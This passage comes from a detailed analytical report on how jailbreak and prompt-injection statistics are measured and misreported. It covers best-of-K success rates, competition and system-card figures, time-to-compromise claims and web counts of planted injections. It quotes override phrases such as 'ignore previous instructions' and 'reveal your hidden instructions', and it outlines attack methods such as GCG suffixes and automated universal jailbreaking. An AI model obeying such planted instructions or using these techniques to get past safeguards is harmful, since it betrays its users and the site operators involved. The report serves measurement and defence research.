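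It would also have changed the ranking of the models. The same backwards calculation for the tree search gives flagged rates of about 16% for Opus 4.8 and 9% for Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1 would have looked much safer. The panel's rates were almost equal, at 8.5% and 8.8%. Franco used different scoring models for the two, which explains how the errors could differ so much.

Using a panel fixes only some of these errors. Franco's judges reviewed only the replies that the scoring model had flagged as successful jailbreaks, so they could remove false successes but couldn't find real ones the model had missed.

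### One try or many

Once the judge has assessed every reply, the tester combines the verdicts into a success rate. The simplest option is the one-shot rate, the share of requests that succeed when the tester tries each one once. Many studies instead report a best-of-K rate, the share that succeed at least once in K tries.

The second rate can be far higher. If a single try has probability *p* of success, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

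best-of-K rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^K

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a real study by Huang and colleagues. Their method leaves the request unchanged but varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They compared it with GCG, an attack that adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request. On Llama 2 13B, they reported a success rate of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

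Chouldechova and colleagues object that the two numbers measure different things. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings for their own method and collected eight replies with each, or 392 per request. They used a scoring model to pick the most promising reply, and the judge ruled on that one. For GCG, they improved the added string over 500 steps but collected only one reply, to the final version. So 0.89 is roughly a best-of-392 rate, and 0.31 is a one-shot rate. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would very probably count as a success for the first method and a failure for the second.

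This doesn't show that GCG is the better attack. To find out, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG a similar number of chances, by testing 392 of the 500 strings it produced during its run.

They also repeated part of the experiment, collecting 49 replies to each request at every setting. The one-shot rate stayed at around 20% except at the most random settings. The best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the model's word choice more random. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none.

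Two sets of requests can have the same average one-shot success rate but different best-of-49 rates. If one request works 40% of the time and another never works, the average one-shot rate is 20%. Within 49 tries, the first will almost certainly succeed and the second won't, so the best-of-49 rate is about 50%. If both requests work 20% of the time, the average is still 20%, but both will almost certainly succeed within 49 tries, so the best-of-49 rate is about 100%.

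Chouldechova and colleagues then asked whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating a plain request. They sent each of the 160 requests written by Chu and colleagues 50 times to Llama 2 7B, without a jailbreak and with the model set to give highly random replies. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreaks, most of them with about 50 tries per request. The best reached 88% on this model, but many of the others did much worse, most of them below 60%.

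The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% doesn't show which approach is stronger. The list also included the questions about dating apps and subscriptions, so some of the successes in both rates will be harmless answers to harmless questions. Anyone who presents a new jailbreak with a best-of-50 rate should show that the jailbreak beats asking the plain question 50 times.

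Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a model never gives a harmful reply but the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, a best-of-392 test will report a 98% success rate, assuming the mistakes are independent. In practice, a judge probably makes similar mistakes on similar replies, so the false success rate would rise more slowly with the number of tries. A judge accurate enough for a one-shot test may still be unusable for a test with hundreds of tries.

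Which type of rate is more useful depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Someone who wants a chatbot to write a scam letter can ask it a hundred times and needs only one good reply, so the best-of-100 rate describes the risk fairly well. An attacker who hides an instruction in a single email to a company may get only one chance, and a failure could alert the company.

Different kinds of success rate may share the same label. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one version of an attack works. GPTFuzzer, a paper on another jailbreaking method, uses the same term for the success rate of the single best version across all requests. If three versions of an attack each work on a different third of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second 33%.

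The meaning of "attempt" also varies. Franco counts a whole tree search as one attempt, though the attacker may rewrite the request many times during it. For the fixed tricks, Franco counts each of the six tricks tried on each request as a separate attempt, for a total of 46,956. The 80 successes against Opus 4.8 are 0.17% of those attempts. If each success involved a different request, the tricks worked on 1.0% of requests, six times the rate per attempt.

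Testers also have to decide how to count requests that get no response. In Franco's tree search, 91% of attempts on Opus 4.8 got a response, compared with 56% on Fable 5. Over all requests, the attack had success rates of 8.5% and 5.0%, which makes Fable 5 look much safer, but among prompts that the models answered, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%. The first pair of numbers is more useful to a company worried about harmful output, since a missing response does no harm, and the second to a researcher studying how the models behave when they do respond.

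### Two headlines from one competition

The results of a public competition, reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), support both an alarming headline and a reassuring one. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran the competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical office where the agent had to keep patients' records private. The agents ran on 22 models.

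Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 62,000 succeeded (the paper's abstract rounds this down to "over 60,000"). That is a success rate of about 3.4%, so the headline "AI agents resist 97% of attacks" would be accurate. But participants broke every model repeatedly on all 44 tasks, so "Every AI agent fails every security test" would also be accurate if one successful attack counts as a failure.

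As with Zscaler's 100%, the number of attacks made the second result very likely. The 1.8 million attempts were spread over 968 combinations of model and task (22 × 44), an average of about 1,860 each. An agent that resisted 399 of every 400 attempts would still have about a 99% chance of failing at least once in 1,860 independent attempts.

The paper's third rate, 12.7%, may confuse readers who try to reproduce it from the totals, because the organisers calculated it from user sessions rather than individual attempts. It is probably higher than 3.4% because a participant could make several attempts in a session. It also combines very different rates for direct injections (5.7%) and indirect ones (27.1%).

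Even the 3.4% depends partly on participants' behaviour. Beginners who tried hopeless ideas lowered it, and anyone who reused a working attack on a second model raised it. Prizes for the number and speed of successes gave people a reason to reuse what worked. In *SoK*, a survey of public data on prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) counted only distinct submissions to two other competitions and found that about 2% succeeded. Removing duplicates changes both the number of successes and the total, so their 2% and Gray Swan's 3.4% are not comparable.

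The judging may also have raised the number of successes. An automated judge assessed attacks first, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants had no reason to appeal when the judge wrongly accepted an attack, so appeals would mostly have corrected wrongful rejections.

The organisers later built a benchmark, a standard set of tests, from the competition. They applied a stricter judge and kept up to five good attacks for each combination of task and model, or 4,700 in all. Models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the tasks with one attack per task, and most came close to 100% with ten. These rates are much higher than 3.4% because the benchmark leaves out the roughly 1.7 million attempts that failed. They apply to an attacker who already has a collection of attacks that have worked before.

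The paper's conclusion mentions "near-100% attack success rates" without repeating how many tries that takes. A reader who read only the conclusion could easily think nearly every attack succeeds.

Most attacks in this competition were prompt injections, but the calculations are the same as for jailbreaks.

### Attack figures in system cards

Developers publish some attack success rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives the success rate of indirect prompt injection after 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Gray Swan ran the tests, using 1,804 attacks from its competitions in 37 scenarios.

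| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Publishing several points on the curve is much better than publishing one, because readers can choose the number of attempts that fits their situation. The 0.1% figure for a single attempt is impressive but needs careful reading.

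An attacker may get far more than 15 chances. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, where AI agents will summarise it. At a 0.1% success rate per inbox, the attack would succeed once on average. The outcomes might not be independent, though, since all the agents would read the same text. The email might fail in every inbox or succeed in many, depending on how well it is written.

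The average also covers very different uses. After 15 attempts, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other software tools. The 4.1% is the most relevant figure for a company that wants an agent to click through websites.

In 23% of the runs testing Fable 5.1, the reply came from the older Opus 4.8, which answers when Anthropic's safety filters block a request. Anthropic argues that the test should reflect what customers will experience. It also reports that the switch made little difference, with attacks succeeding in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered.

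The biggest limitation is that the attacks were fixed in advance. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, and Anthropic left out results for models that participants attacked in the competitions, since some attacks would suit those models especially well. Fable 5.1 therefore faced attacks that people designed for other models. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create "a false sense of security".

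In a harder test reported in the same card, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models. Without Anthropic's extra protection against prompt injection, the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With that protection, it succeeded in 2.05% of attempts, and at least once in 18 scenarios.

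This test reverses the order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in the table. Fable 5.1 looked safer against the fixed attacks, but the trained attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5 without the extra protection, less than a third of the rate for Fable 5.1. The difference in tasks doesn't explain the reversal. The first test covers several kinds of work and the second only coding, but Fable 5.1 did very well on coding in the first test.

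The second test may exaggerate the danger because, as Anthropic points out, real attackers rarely know the exact system they are targeting and risk detection each time they try. The test may also understate the danger, because Gray Swan didn't let the attacker learn from the new models, and an attacker who could practise on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

Using the formula to calculate the success rate for 100 or 200 attempts from a one-attempt rate can give a badly wrong result. VentureBeat's report on the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives an example. When that model operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The formula predicts a 79% success rate by the eighth attempt and near-certain success long before the 200th.

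The formula fails here because it assumes that every scenario is equally easy to attack. If some are easy and others nearly impossible, the attacker succeeds on the easy ones within a few attempts and keeps failing on the rest. The 17.8% is an average over both kinds. The formula shows how quickly a rate can rise, but finding the actual rate after 200 attempts requires a test with 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered that rate, but only to 57.1%.

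Comparisons between developers require even more care. Among the other companies' models in Anthropic's card, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Such large gaps probably reflect real differences. But Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's standard filters on, while Anthropic understands that the other companies' models ran on their public services, which may or may not include similar protection.

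These figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 came out later in September and reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. A card for Fable 5.2 was out by November, and Mowshowitz's long review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes the card's prompt injection results. Anyone who quotes a rate from a system card should therefore name the exact model version, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use.

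### Proving that a flaw exists

Many people who attack AI systems aren't trying to measure a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, can provide an "existence proof" that the system is capable of some bad behaviour. Their criticism applies to success rates that people might compare.

If one participant in Gray Swan's competition gets the medical office's agent to reveal another patient's records, a hospital that uses a similar agent knows that such a leak is possible. The hospital can then block its agent's access to other patients' files without knowing how often the attack works. The participant doesn't need a representative list of requests or a fixed number of attempts to show this. The success has to be genuine, but someone can check that by reading a single conversation.

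Proof that a model can be broken is less useful to someone choosing between models. Participants found a way to break all 22 models on all 44 tasks, and that result alone gives a buyer no reason to prefer one model to another. To choose a model, or to find out whether an update has made one safer, the buyer needs success rates from tests with the same requests, similar attackers, the same number of tries and a judge whose errors are known for each model.

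A failed attack also does not prove that a flaw is absent. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which is good evidence that it resists the attack tested. But Damianakis and Psounis found that widely used benchmarks for AI agents cover only some of the ways to build a prompt injection, and that participants in one competition favoured methods that those benchmarks rarely include.

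## How time-to-compromise figures are produced: the 42-second claim

The claim that a jailbreak takes 42 seconds is a time to compromise, and it has a clear source. Pillar Security published it on 9 October 2024. Sarig, the company's chief executive, gave these results from more than 2,000 applications built on language models:

- 20% of jailbreak attempts got past an application's safeguards.
- An attack took 42 seconds on average.
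- A successful attack took five interactions on average.
- 90% of successful attacks leaked sensitive data.

The results come from telemetry, which covered three months according to Security Boulevard's *Attacks on GenAI Models Can Take Seconds, Often Succeed*. Their value depends on what Pillar counted as an attack and how it timed one.

### What Pillar discloses

Pillar gives the full report to people who fill in a download form. Most readers will see only the announcement and Sarig's download page. Neither gives the number of attacks or explains how Pillar recognised them, how it chose the applications, or who decided that an attack had succeeded. Anyone who plans to rely on the 42-second figure should check the full report for those details first.

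Pillar can't time an attack that its software misses. Software that looks for familiar phrases will catch crude attacks, which are often over quickly, but may miss a user who spends an hour gradually manipulating a chatbot. The three techniques that Pillar saw most often were telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, making forceful demands, and disguising a request in an encoding called Base64. All three are easy for software to spot, so they may have been the most common in Pillar's data either because most attacks are crude or because Pillar mainly caught the crude ones.

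The attackers may not all be criminals either. Some attacks were "motivated by curiosity or mischief", according to the full report as quoted by Security Boulevard. Customer support applications received a quarter of all attacks, so the data could well include bored customers trying to trick a shop's chatbot.

The published 20% success rate and five interactions could be the same finding expressed in two ways. If each message counts as an attempt and has an independent 20% chance of success, an attacker who keeps going needs five messages on average (1 ÷ 0.2 = 5) and has a 67% chance of at least one success in five messages. If an attempt is a whole conversation, the match is a coincidence and the chance per conversation is only 20%.

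The other clue is the speed, because five interactions in 42 seconds leave only 8.4 seconds for each one, including the time the model takes to reply. Someone who types 40 words a minute writes fewer than six words in that time. Many of the attackers were probably pasting in prepared text or running a script, and Sarig mentions tools that generate large numbers of attack variations. One person with such a tool could add thousands of very short attacks to the data and pull down the overall average.

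An application's telemetry can't include any preparation the attacker did before the first message. An attacker might spend an evening on a forum looking for a jailbreak, test it on another chatbot and then use it successfully in 42 seconds. The short time matters to a security team that hopes to notice attacks in progress, but it is a poor measure of how much work a successful attack requires.

### Executing an attack and breaking through

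Reporters described the 42 seconds in two ways. Security Boulevard wrote that it was the average time to "execute a jailbreak attack", and BetaNews' *Attacks on GenAI see sensitive data leaked* used nearly the same words. TechRepublic's *20% of Generative AI 'Jailbreak' Attacks Succeed, With 90% Exposing Sensitive Data* said that attackers needed 42 seconds "to break through". These are different quantities, because the average time to execute an attack includes attacks that fail.

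Suppose 100 people attack a chatbot. Twenty succeed after two minutes, and the other 80 give up after an average of 22.5 seconds. The average attack lasts 42 seconds, but a successful attack takes nearly three times as long. With other numbers, successful attacks could average less than 42 seconds.

Sarig's wording supports both versions. The main text of the announcement gives 42 seconds as the time to "complete an attack" and uses "successful" only for the five interactions. A Q&A further down gives the figure as the time for "successful jailbreak attacks", and Jackson's version agrees with the Q&A. But Security Boulevard describes the shortest recorded time, four seconds, as the length of an "attack attempt", which suggests that Pillar timed failed attempts too.

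The 90% figure is also easy to misread because it covers only successful attacks. Sarig puts it under the heading "High Success Rate of Data Theft", and Jackson's headline could give the impression that it covers all attacks, although the article itself states the limit. At Pillar's rates, 100 attempts would produce 20 successes and 18 leaks, so about 18% of attempts leaked data. This assumes that both rates cover the same attacks, but the 20% is for jailbreak attempts, while the 90% is for "successful attacks", which may include other kinds of prompt injection.

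Some of those leaks may have been harmless. An entry for Sarig's report in Cyentia's library of security research lists prompt leaking as the main way that successful attacks exposed sensitive information. Prompt leaking means getting an application to reveal the hidden instructions its developer wrote. Those instructions might contain confidential business data, or they might only tell a chatbot to be polite and stay on topic.

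All of this describes 2024, when attackers most often targeted GPT-4 and Llama 3. Pillar Security's list of its posts runs to October 2026 and includes no second edition of the study. In November 2026, the Q&A below the original announcement still gave the 42-second figure in the present tense, so a reader arriving from a search engine could mistake it for a current one.

### Attackers who never succeed

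If the 42 seconds covers only successful attacks, it leaves out four-fifths of the attempts. Suppose ten people each spend up to an hour trying to jailbreak a chatbot. One succeeds after 30 seconds, another succeeds after 54 seconds, and the other eight are still trying when the hour ends. The average time for the two successful attempts is 42 seconds.

| How the tester summarises the ten sessions | Result |
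|---|---|
| Average time of the successful attacks | 42 seconds |
| Average of all ten, counting each unfinished attack as one hour | 48 minutes |
| Median of all ten | More than an hour |
| Total time spent, divided by the number of successes | 4 hours |

The 48-minute figure is too low, since the eight unfinished attacks would all have taken more than an hour, if they ever succeeded. The median, or middle time, falls among the unfinished attacks. The 4-hour figure would be a good estimate if an attacker were as likely to succeed in the fiftieth minute as in the first, but both successes came in the first minute. The best summary is probably that two people in ten succeeded within a minute and nobody else did within an hour.

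Averaging only the successes can also make a weaker system look stronger. If a third person succeeds after 50 minutes, the average for successful attacks rises from 42 seconds to about 17 minutes. The chatbot now seems to take about 24 times as long to break, although more people have broken it. If the developer then fixed the flaw that the third person used, the average would fall back to 42 seconds, and a journalist might report that the update had made the chatbot much easier to jailbreak.

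Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They usually plot the share of patients still alive at each point in time, which lets them include the survivors without guessing when they will die. Testers of AI systems could plot the share of attackers who have succeeded by each minute.

Telemetry makes this harder, because real attackers give up and nobody knows how close they were to succeeding. Someone who fails on Monday and succeeds on Tuesday with a better prompt may also appear in the data as two attackers, the second of whom succeeded very quickly. Sarig reports that attackers often try dozens of times. That is hard to reconcile with an average of five interactions unless such persistence is rare, the software splits long efforts into several attacks, or the average leaves out failures.

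### Zscaler's 16 minutes

Every system Zscaler tested failed, so Zscaler did not have the problem of unfinished attacks. Its report gives a median of 16 minutes to the first critical failure, and 90% of systems failed within 1 hour 27 minutes. The fastest failure took one second. The median suits times like these because a few very long attacks can dominate a mean. For example, 99 attacks of six seconds and one of an hour have a mean of about 42 seconds and a median of six seconds.

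Zscaler's test was largely automated. The company ran more than 222,000 attacks, and the time to the first failure depends partly on how fast its software sent them. In 16 minutes, software can send 960 attacks at one per second, but only 96 at one every ten seconds. Running two copies of the software at once could roughly halve the time without any change to the system being tested. The order of the attacks also matters, because a tester who starts with the most effective ones will see a failure sooner. Zscaler gives neither the speed nor the order in its account of the test.

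Zscaler also reports that the very first test found a critical vulnerability in 72% of enterprises, which is hard to reconcile with the median of 16 minutes. If a test were a single prompt, most enterprises would have failed within seconds. A "test" may therefore be a batch of prompts that takes several minutes, or the clock may have started while Zscaler was still setting up. The mismatch may also arise partly because the 72% is a share of enterprises, while the median is taken across systems.

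Zscaler reports that the AI system failed in 60% of attacks that used a single prompt. At that rate, the software would need fewer than two prompts on average to produce a failure. Either each prompt took many minutes, which seems unlikely, or most of the failures weren't critical. Without a definition of "critical", a reader can't tell what happened at the 16-minute mark.

In the summary of its main findings, Zscaler nevertheless restates the result as a claim that most enterprise AI systems "can be breached in just 16 minutes". Most readers take a breach to mean that an intruder got in, but the failures included off-topic replies, which don't let anyone in. CIO Dive kept closer to the measurement by writing that systems had their "first major failure" after a median of 16 minutes. New India Abroad reported a "median compromise time".

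Zscaler also describes the attackers inconsistently. Its press release attributes the times to "controlled scans", which suggests software. A Zscaler brochure for executives in Australia and New Zealand gives the same three times, but a footnote describes tests in which "ethical hackers emulate real-world threat actors". Both descriptions may be accurate if people set up the scans. A person typing prompts by hand would probably need much longer than 16 minutes to send as many as a scan does, though a skilled person might need fewer prompts.

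### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is much harder to achieve than anything Pillar describes. The jailbreak must work across a range of harmful requests, and the answers it produces must be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A simple trick could therefore break an application in 42 seconds even if an expert would need many hours to find a universal jailbreak for it.

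The institute compared two systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to compromise, with an expert finding and applying a publicly known attack. The second took over 7 hours, and the institute had to develop a new attack.

The 10 minutes doesn't include the time it took to devise the public attack. If nobody had published it, the first system might have taken hours as well. Likewise, the 7 hours applies only to the first person to break the second system. Someone who got hold of the finished jailbreak could probably use it within minutes, until the developer fixed the weakness. The institute thinks a novice starting from nothing would need far longer than 7 hours.

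The institute gives only one time for each system, so luck could account for some of the 40-fold difference. Suppose an expert is equally likely to succeed at any moment of a search. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first in one case out of 41. If the second system were ten times as hard, this would happen in one case out of five. The second system was very probably harder, but the 40-fold difference is not a reliable measure of how much harder.

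The difference may also depend partly on which companies made the systems. Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, said in December 2025 that the latest models from different companies could take from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours to compromise. The institute hasn't named the two systems in its comparison or said whether the same company made both. If different companies made them, some of the gap may reflect how much each company spends on safeguards rather than what changed in six months. Computer Weekly reported an increase "across multiple model generations", which suggests a longer trend than two results can show.

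Davies also compared types of request on a single model. A jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, and one for other harmful content took about 10 minutes. Both figures come from the talk, in which Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones. The text of the institute's report gives no times for this gap, though it adds that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. The 10-minute figure in the six-month comparison is a separate result, for biological requests on a much less protected system.

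The 10-minute figure for other content is more relevant to a company that runs a customer service chatbot. Its customers are more likely to ask for something offensive than for help with a pathogen, and the safeguards that take experts hours to defeat may not cover offensive content.

The institute (AISI) had not published a second edition of its trends report by late October 2026, according to a list of its posts. The only jailbreak time from 2026 comes from a newspaper. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May that ran in The Star, reports that Davies's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

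This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10 minutes and the 7 hours, so it doesn't show that safeguards became slightly weaker. The request was about hacking, not biology, and the article doesn't say whether the jailbreak was universal. It might be better compared with the 10 minutes that non-biological content took on the model Davies described in 2025. If so, OpenAI may now be defending hacking requests almost as well as developers were already defending biological ones, though that is a lot to infer from one attack on one model.

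Expert hours are also becoming harder to interpret because experts now use machines for much of the work. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star reports that the team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of questions and prompts to another chatbot, which eventually gave a recipe for making a lethal mixture at home. If an expert spends 20 minutes starting a program and it finds a jailbreak ten hours later, the time to compromise could be 20 minutes or more than ten hours. A cost in dollars, which FAR.AI chose for its leaderboard, could at least include both the expert's time and the computer's.

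## Estimating how common prompt injection is

There are at least five answers to how common prompt injection is, because people count different things:

- the share of AI applications that an attacker could inject
- the share of web pages that contain an injection
- the share of prompts that a security product flags
- the number of flaws that researchers report to companies for a reward
- the share of organisations that an attack has harmed

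Suppose a travel agency runs one chatbot, which reads web pages. A tester gets it to follow instructions hidden on a page, so 100% of the agency's AI applications are vulnerable. Over a year the chatbot reads a million pages. Eight contain an injection, and it follows none of them. The agency's filter flags 2,000 of the pages, nearly all by mistake. Two researchers report the flaw, up from one the year before, so reports have doubled. The agency loses nothing. Depending on which figure they chose, a journalist could accurately describe the problem as universal, very rare, growing fast or harmless.

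### Applications that an attacker could inject

The HouYi researchers' 86%, which dates from 2023, is a share of this kind. If their 36 applications had been a random sample, the true share would probably have been between 71% and 94%. But nobody has a complete list of AI applications to sample from, and developers have since replaced the models behind the ones that existed in 2023. (The 73% claim would also belong here if anyone could produce the audits behind it.)

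The share of applications vulnerable to prompt injection doesn't measure the potential damage, since a slogan generator counts the same as an assistant that can read a company's email. Like Zscaler's 100%, the share also rises with the number of attacks tried, because language models can't reliably separate instructions from the text they are processing.

### Injections on the public web

The most detailed count of real injections dates from April 2026. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covers 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is a site's address, such as www.example.com). They worked in three steps:

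1. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", from earlier research and reports, and added variants with different wording.
2. They searched every page for all the phrases at once and found 27,860 matches.
3. Two reviewers sorted the matches, judging similar ones in groups, to separate instructions aimed at an AI system from text that only discusses such instructions, as a tutorial does.

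The reviewers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. More than half of the matches were false alarms, so a company's count of "detections" that nobody has checked may also include many false alarms.

The result is about eight affected pages per million, or one in 124,000. An AI agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would come across an injection about every four months, but real agents don't browse at random. The rate was lower on the 10,000 most popular sites and highest on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. An attacker can also send an agent to a page, for example with a link in an email.

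Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections by searching for the same kind of phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. Because these came from phrase searches, they have no useful denominator. The combined total of 15,387 is good for studying what injections look like, but only the 12,075 should be compared with the 1.2 billion addresses. The paper's abstract puts the larger total next to the 1.2 billion, so readers can easily calculate the wrong rate.

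Counting pages and counting hosts can also give very different impressions. One prompt, asking for a story about a given topic, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, probably because the site's owner had added it to a template. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost always once per host. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, and the number of hosts is the better measure of how many operators do this. The number of pages is more informative for job adverts and other material that customers upload to a large site.

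### What the injections are for

Many of the injections are not attacks in the usual sense. The table covers all 15,387, and an injection can appear in more than one row.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | If you are an AI, include a certain word |
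| Overriding instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore all previous instructions |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal your hidden instructions |

Khodayari and colleagues class data protection and the detection of AI visitors as defensive. Because a prompt can fall into more than one category, the defensive share could be between 27% and 47%. They class disruption as offensive, which is debatable. A site owner who tells uninvited data-collecting programs to return random numbers may see it as self-defence, and the researchers describe conflict between site owners and automated data collection as the main setting for these prompts.

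Clearly hostile prompts were rare. Thirteen tried to steal data, and 157 others contained commands such as one to delete a database. Another 48 promoted a job candidate, presumably to software that screens applications.

About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display, such as HTTP headers (technical information a server sends with a page) or comments in the page's code. The reviewers accepted every match in a header as genuine. This is reasonable, since nobody publishes a tutorial in a header, but it means the reviewers decided about half of the 15,387 cases by a blanket rule.

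Many injections last a long time. Of the affected Common Crawl pages that had an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. This figure can't be used to calculate how much the number of injections grew over the year, because the team only looked back from pages that had an injection in October 2025 and would have missed any page whose owner had removed one before then. Removal seems to be common, since 34% of the injections placed in ordinary page elements no longer appeared when the team reloaded pages in January 2026.

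### How often the injections work

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the prompts they found change a model's behaviour. They chose 100 different prompts and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. People checked the replies from all 5,200 trials.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
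| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's full response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models that received plain text followed 8.0% of injections, the highest rate, while the two closed-source models followed 0.6% across all formats. Plain text is probably riskier because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. In six cases a model identified the injection but still followed it.

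The errors arose because some pages were too long for some models, and the team warns against counting a failure to answer as resistance. Still, leaving out the trials with errors would raise the success rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4% for HTML and from 0.2% to about 0.3% for full responses, so the format seems to matter for other reasons too.

Multiplying these rates by the number of injections on the web would be misleading. The team tested 100 distinct prompts, but on real pages a few prompts recur so often that 54 templates account for 95% of cases. The rates could also be too low for plain text. A prompt in a header never reaches a model that receives only the text, so if the 100 included any of those, the success rate among prompts that reached the models was above 3.9%.

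Summarising a page is also a mild test. The team counted an injection as successful when the model added a silly sentence to a summary, but didn't measure whether an agent with access to email or payments would do something harmful.

### Why the count is a lower bound

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their search phrases are in English and cover known kinds of injection, so the search misses injections that use other languages, disguised text or new wording. It also can't read instructions inside images. Common Crawl has few pages that require a login, and a malicious site could show an injection only to AI agents and serve everyone else a clean page.

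The search missed an unknown number of injections. It was most likely to miss those written by the most skilled attackers, which may partly explain why data theft is rare in the table. The figure of 9,676 is a minimum for pages with any kind of injection, but it can't be used as a minimum for pages with malicious ones, because many of those pages contain only a request that AI companies leave their content alone.

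### Google's 32% rise

In April 2026, Google published a similar search under the title *AI threats in the wild*. It also used Common Crawl and began by looking for phrases typical of prompt injection. Google's Gemini model then classified each match by intent, and people reviewed the results. Google found pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests for AI systems to stay away, and some helpful instructions, such as one asking AI systems to add context to a summary. It found few attempts to steal data or destroy files, and most of those looked like experiments by individual site owners.

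Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300, which almost certainly would not be.

Khodayari and colleagues found prompts that tried to steal data or run destructive commands on about 150 pages, using half of one edition and the two other search engines. If Google's malicious category was similar, a 32% rise would mean roughly a few dozen to a hundred more pages. Google may have defined the category more broadly, which would make the number higher.

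The number of injections could also rise by 32% simply because one edition of the archive was larger than another, since Google says that each monthly edition has 2 to 3 billion pages. The post calls the change a "relative increase" but doesn't explain whether the figure was adjusted for edition size.

Google says the attacks it found were unsophisticated, and SecurityWeek included that point in its report. The increase is some evidence that more people are experimenting with malicious injections, but not that more injections succeed. Three months of data is also too little to project the increase forward.

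### Prompts that a security product flags

A web search finds injections that an AI system might later read, while a product that checks prompts on their way into a model can count the injections that reach it. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) uses data from such products. The security company found that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of everything it observed in May. Detections of short ones stayed roughly the same.

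The report doesn't make clear what the 1% is a share of. Its text refers to "everything observed", and Check Point Research's online summary refers to "observed prompts". But the chart in the report shows separate detection rates for short and long prompts, which suggests that the 1% may be a share of long prompts only. If one prompt in ten were long, 1% of long prompts would be 0.1% of all prompts. The chart also plots a median, without labels to show whether it is taken across customers, days or something else.

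A fivefold rise to nearly 1% implies a starting point of nearly 0.2%. At that level, false alarms could make up much of the figure. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless long prompt in 500 would produce a rate of 0.2% with no attacks. An update to the detector between March and May could cause a sharp rise in the measured rate, as could a few new customers whose staff work with documents about security.

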